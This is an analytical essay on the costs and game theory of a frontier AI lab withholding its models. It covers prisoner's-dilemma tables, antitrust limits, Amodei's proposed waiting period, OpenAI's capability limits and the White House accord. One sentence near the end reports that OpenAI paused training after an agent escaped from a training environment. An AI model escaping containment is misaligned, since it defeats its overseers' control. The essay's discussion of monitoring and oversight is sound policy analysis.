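GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. By then, the American researchers had received the credit, and those at MIT had patented RSA. GCHQ earned nothing from the invention and made little use of it while it was ahead. It was unsure whether the method was secure, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*.

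Secrecy also limited what GCHQ understood about its own discovery. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's staff did not see the method as a solution to the problem of managing keys, and did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Both uses were obvious to people protecting business and personal messages, but not to people working for the military. A lab that uses its best model only for AI research could miss valuable uses in the same way.

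GCHQ could afford this because taxpayers funded it and it had no sales to lose. A frontier lab would also have a much shorter lead, since Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within a year.

### Could a government pay a lab to hold back?

Lockheed could bear the F-22 export ban because the government had paid for development, the Air Force was sure to buy at least some aircraft, and the company had other products. Frontier labs also have other products, since they can keep selling older models. Investors have paid for much of the labs' development in advance, but they expect a profit, whereas the Air Force wanted only the aircraft. No government has promised to buy enough from a lab to replace its other customers.

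Government work is a very small part of Anthropic's business. The company expected more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That would be about 0.7% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic made the forecast before the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its models.

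A government would need to spend far more to support a lab than it does to support an arms maker. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for the year from October 2026 is more than the United States spent on the F-22 programme over more than two decades, before adjusting for inflation. A government could reduce the cost by paying only for a delay of a few months, or by buying exclusive use of one model while the lab sold the others.

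A dominant customer might also demand fewer restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). The government then named the company a supply-chain risk, cut federal agencies off from it, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. A federal court that reviewed the government's reasons called the supporting record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

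The dispute ended a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026). That is only slightly more than Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter. The company was more worried about its other customers. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had raised concerns with the company, and talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million had run into trouble.

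Rao was trying to persuade a judge, so he had reason to stress the damage. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, although it might have grown faster without the dispute. The district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic could afford to keep refusing because nearly all its revenue came from other customers, and a lab that got most of its income from the government would have found it much harder.

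## What does holding back cost when rivals do not, and can rules change that?

No government has offered to replace the sales a lab loses by withholding a model, so how much it loses depends largely on its competitors. Customers have nowhere better to go if the competitors hold back too, but otherwise the lab may lose them for good. Each lab has to decide without knowing what the others will do, which can push all of them to release models they would rather have kept private for longer.

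### A game between two labs

Suppose Alder, the invented lab from earlier, has a single rival called Birch. Each has finished a strong model and must either release it or withhold it. The table scores the outcomes in points, which stand for everything a lab cares about, including profit, market position and avoiding disaster.

| | Birch holds | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 47 each | Alder 26, Birch 61 |
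| Alder releases | Alder 61, Birch 26 | 42 each |

The labs do better if both hold than if both release, because neither takes customers from the other and both have time to finish their safeguards. But if Birch holds, Alder scores 61 by releasing and only 47 by holding. If Birch releases, Alder scores 42 by releasing and 26 by holding. Alder should therefore release no matter what Birch does. Birch faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both release and each scores 42, 5 points less than if both had held.

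Holding alone also strengthens the rival. If Birch releases, Alder loses 16 points by holding, and Birch gains 19.

Now suppose a government imposes a penalty on any lab that releases.

| Penalty for releasing | Alder's score if Birch holds | Alder's score if Birch releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release 61, hold 47 | Release 42, hold 26 | Both release |
| 15 points | Release 46, hold 47 | Release 27, hold 26 | Both hold or both release |
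| 20 points | Release 41, hold 47 | Release 22, hold 26 | Both hold |

With a penalty of 15 points, each lab does best by copying the other, so neither gains by switching alone once both are holding or both are releasing. Alder should hold if it thinks Birch is more likely than not to hold. A believable promise from Birch to hold could therefore persuade Alder to do the same, while a rumour that Birch is about to launch could lead Alder to release. A penalty above 16, such as 20, makes holding best whatever the other lab does. A penalty below 14 is too small to change either lab's choice.

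Lawsuits or angry customers could have the same effect as a fine. So could conscience, if a lab's leaders counted the possible harm to the public as a loss of 20 points.

### Bigger leads, hidden use and more rivals

Real labs are rarely equally advanced. If Alder is six months ahead, Birch has nothing comparable to release, so Alder gives up 14 points by withholding its model but does not risk dropping to 26 until Birch catches up. A lab in second place would face that risk immediately. Anthropic was in roughly Alder's position when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

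The game also assumes that everyone can see what each lab does. Outsiders notice a general release immediately, but they may never learn that a lab has used a private model to build its successor. If the rule covers private use as well, the chance of getting caught matters as much as the penalty. With a 50% chance of detection, a rule-breaker facing a 20-point penalty loses 10 points on average, which is too little to deter anyone. Inspectors would have to catch more than 80% of violations to make obeying the rule best in every case.

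The more rivals Alder has, the less it can count on all of them to hold. Suppose the penalty is 15 points, each rival is 90% likely to hold, and a single release is enough to end the arrangement. With one rival, the chance that the arrangement survives is 90%, and Alder should hold. With four rivals, the chance that all of them hold is 66%. With seven, it is 48%, and Alder should release even though each rival is still 90% likely to hold.

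Restraint is easier when labs face the same choice repeatedly, as they do when they launch new models every few months. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to release every model once the other breaks the promise. A lab that breaks the promise gains 14 points once but loses 5 points in every later round. Keeping the promise is the better choice if a point in the next round is worth at least 74% of a point now, which is true for any business with ordinary patience. But a lab may believe that the next model will decide who reaches superintelligence first. It would then expect no later rounds, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter it.

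### How soon rivals catch up

According to Parekh's summary of remarks by Dario Amodei, US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A nine-week hold like the one on Mythos would use up about two-thirds of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only a sixth to a third of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

The events of 2026 fit the shorter figure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, 95 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI had a private model with strong hacking ability within about three months. Nobody has published a direct comparison, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's model matched Mythos. By the third quarter, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical use for a while. The two companies' private mathematics models also produced major results within weeks of each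 other that autumn.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, matter more when a lab withholds a model to prevent misuse. Users who have the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model later. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If these labs are 6 to 12 months behind, an open-weight model as capable as one that Anthropic withheld in April 2026 would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. From then on, withholding Anthropic's model would protect hardly anyone, although the delay would still have given defenders time to repair their software.

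Closing this gap by law would be politically difficult. In July 2026 nearly every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort and OpenAI joined after a short delay, but Anthropic did not sign.

A lab that sells its best model also helps rivals catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, the output would have cost about $800,000 at $25 per million tokens, far less than it cost to train the model.

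In the game, suppose copying by rivals takes 10 points from a lab that releases alone. Its score drops from 61 to 51, so releasing beats holding by only 4 points instead of 14. Distillation therefore reduces what a leading lab gives up by withholding its model, though withholding it entirely is a drastic way to prevent copying. The lab can also ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning while still serving honest customers.

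### Safety policies that allow for competitors

Labs' own safety policies account for what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

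Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and instead planned to delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has no explicit provision for lowering safeguards in response to competitors, but the company wrote that its security measures would be much less effective if other developers didn't adopt them.

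A clause like this makes restraint easier to promise, because it limits how long a lab can be stuck with 26 points while its rival has 61. It also weakens the promise, because the lab itself judges whether a competitor has gone ahead, when it badly wants to launch. If two labs have matching clauses, one careless release could lead both to loosen their safeguards.

### Why labs can't simply agree to wait

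Alder and Birch would both gain by signing a contract to hold back, but in the United States that contract could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit what they sell, courts usually condemn the deal without asking whether it did any good.

Good intentions about safety are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

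A lab may still decide on its own to withhold a model, and labs may jointly ask the government for regulation. They can probably share safety research too. A private deal to postpone launches or cap the size of training runs would carry much more antitrust risk. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The president can also approve certain voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The simplest solution is a law that binds every lab, because a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with anyone.

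### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- A company must assess the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test frontier models, and the government can block a release or internal use.
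- Independent evaluators must work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait.
- The government can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

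Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a mostly critical response.

The powers to block models would make withholding less of a disadvantage, since a cautious lab would no longer fall behind one that released a similar model without adequate safeguards. The waiting period would protect a lab that takes its time over research, because its rivals would have to wait too, but it would also give the lab more reason to sell a model early. For up to 90 days, the lab could neither make money from a private model nor use it to build the next one, and the chips that researchers would have used to run it could serve customers instead.

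Anthropic has begun a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future ones more capable, although safety and security researchers can use it. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and began moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

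These steps burden Anthropic but not its rivals. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait over a 60-day one suggests how much it is willing to lose by acting alone, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. He also expects a "race to the top" to make up for some of the loss. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice too. He hopes, in effect, that holding will earn Anthropic extra points in the game by helping it recruit. Anthropic's shares also rose on the day of the announcement, but there is little reason to think the delay was the cause.

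### How much time the waits would buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far each of these measures would delay two milestones (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
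|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its staff will have found better methods, so the new model should be stronger than the one they could have started in November. These figures are medians from wide ranges and depend on the group's view that AI will soon speed up research a great deal.

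Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reached a similar conclusion with much simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control of its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He called that inadequate and argued that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

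Häggström's moral argument doesn't depend on how much ground a lab would lose to rivals, and in the game it amounts to a very large penalty from conscience. Even so, a lab that stopped alone might not make the world safer, because Birch would still release its model and would have 19 more points for building the next one. He answers that stopping would also alarm the public, which might lead governments to restrain the other labs.

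The steps are small compared with Amodei's own target. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it well. Lifland estimates that even the full legal wait would provide less than half a year. He supports the wait but wants it to be longer. He would also limit how much compute labs can use for AI research, which he thinks would work better than thresholds that depend on proof of safety. Regulators can count chips, but the science of judging whether a model is safe is still immature.

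### Patel's rule on release

Patel proposes adding a condition to Amodei's waiting period, that no model should help build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. Under this condition, for example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable had also been publicly available for that long.

Patel's rule would penalize withholding more than any other proposal, because the waiting period before a lab can use a model for research starts only when the lab releases it. A lab that held a model back for nine weeks would wait 153 days, or about five months, which is longer than the usual gap between American labs. Under Amodei's rule, the waiting period starts whether or not the lab sells the model, so the same lab would wait at most 90 days.

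Patel deliberately makes this a disadvantage for labs, because he wants the public and governments to see what labs can do before the next model arrives. He would still let labs take the time they need to build safeguards. But every extra week of testing would delay research by a week, so labs would be under pressure to ignore doubts about their classifiers. Labs that learn to build good safeguards quickly would also benefit. The rule would work best for models whose main danger is misuse and worst for models that nobody should be using.

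### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

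The company suggests measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2 raised to the average of –log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. An inspector could run this test on a private model as easily as on a public one, so the limit could cover internal use. However, a lab could stay within the limit and still get far ahead, because later training can make a model much better at writing software or using a computer without improving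 its predictions of ordinary text.

Labs would lose less by withholding models under a shared limit, because no rival could offer a model above it. But labs behind the leader could keep improving up to the limit while the leader waited there, so the leader would lose its advantage. An equal waiting period for every lab would do more to preserve their current ranking.

OpenAI said that it had unilaterally paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company has also proposed limits on AI capabilities. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that it did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until somebody fills those gaps, the proposal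 does not change how much a lab loses by withholding a model. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, described the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

### The White House accord and the staff letter

The labs had already made one joint commitment on 29 September, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, frontier developers should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent directors oversee the system (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

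The accord barely changes what a lab loses by withholding a model. It contains no waiting period or capability limit, and although Trump called it morally binding, it creates no legal duties. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, signed it only 17 days after Amodei's first essay, which he had opposed, so he probably did not expect the accord to slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Outside auditors could still make a later agreement easier to enforce, because they could notice hidden use. The regular meetings might also help labs trust each other, but a two-page voluntary document does not exempt the labs from antitrust law.

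In a July open letter, 1,134 people who worked at AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). Both companies endorsed the letter. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, according to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026).

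The letter did not oblige any lab to hold back, so it did not directly change what a lab loses by doing so. If the government developed reliable ways to check what labs do with private models, hidden use would be less of a problem, and each lab could hold back with less fear that its rivals were cheating. The signatures suggest that a lab that slows down along with its competitors need not fear a staff revolt.

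Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the whole frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". His objection fits the game with a 15-point penalty. If a lab slows down unpredictably, its rivals have little reason to expect it to hold back next time, so they release their models.

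### Should the labs write the rules?

Some critics object more to who is proposing these steps than to their size. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that in a report on 4 June, Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for its stock market listing. A company that expects to be ahead has an interest in rules that stop others from overtaking it.

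Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this case at length about Amodei's September essay. He accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought every proposal would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would be imposing practices the company already followed. He also doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in the bank and provides penalties for it, whereas evaluators who sit beside much better-paid engineers may soon want to join them. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

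METR has so far done better than Karpf feared, publicly calling Anthropic's main risk report inadequate. But Anthropic invited the evaluators in and could ask them to leave. Amodei's November proposal would partly address this objection by requiring evaluators and letting the government block models. It would not resolve the complaint that a leading company is designing its own supervision.

Mowshowitz has a different reason for distrust. He thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate, so a race to adopt them isn't worthwhile if it also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that Anthropic could set an example from second place, although he thinks the example would be less effective.

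Other sceptics doubt that any slowdown can happen. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave it "zero chance" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk has since responded favourably to Amodei's September essay and signed the White House accord. Neither required him to give anything up, so Giansiracusa could still be right.

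### Losing ground to China

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Anthropic said in June, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The lead over China limits how long American labs can wait. If Lifland's estimates are right, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do most office work by 3.5 to 5 months, or about 30% to just over 80% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up no more than about 15% of the lead. The year or two Amodei would like is at least as long as the whole lead.

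These figures probably overstate the loss, because the lead partly depends on what American labs do. Chinese developers learn from American models and, if Anthropic's accusations are correct, distil them. If American labs released stronger models more slowly, Chinese labs would have less to copy and might slow down too. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Stricter controls could lengthen the lead and so reduce what labs lose by waiting, although they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

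Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so the United States can't do it by slowing down alone. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Labs would lose less by withholding models under such a deal than under any domestic law, provided each country could verify what the other was doing. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other.
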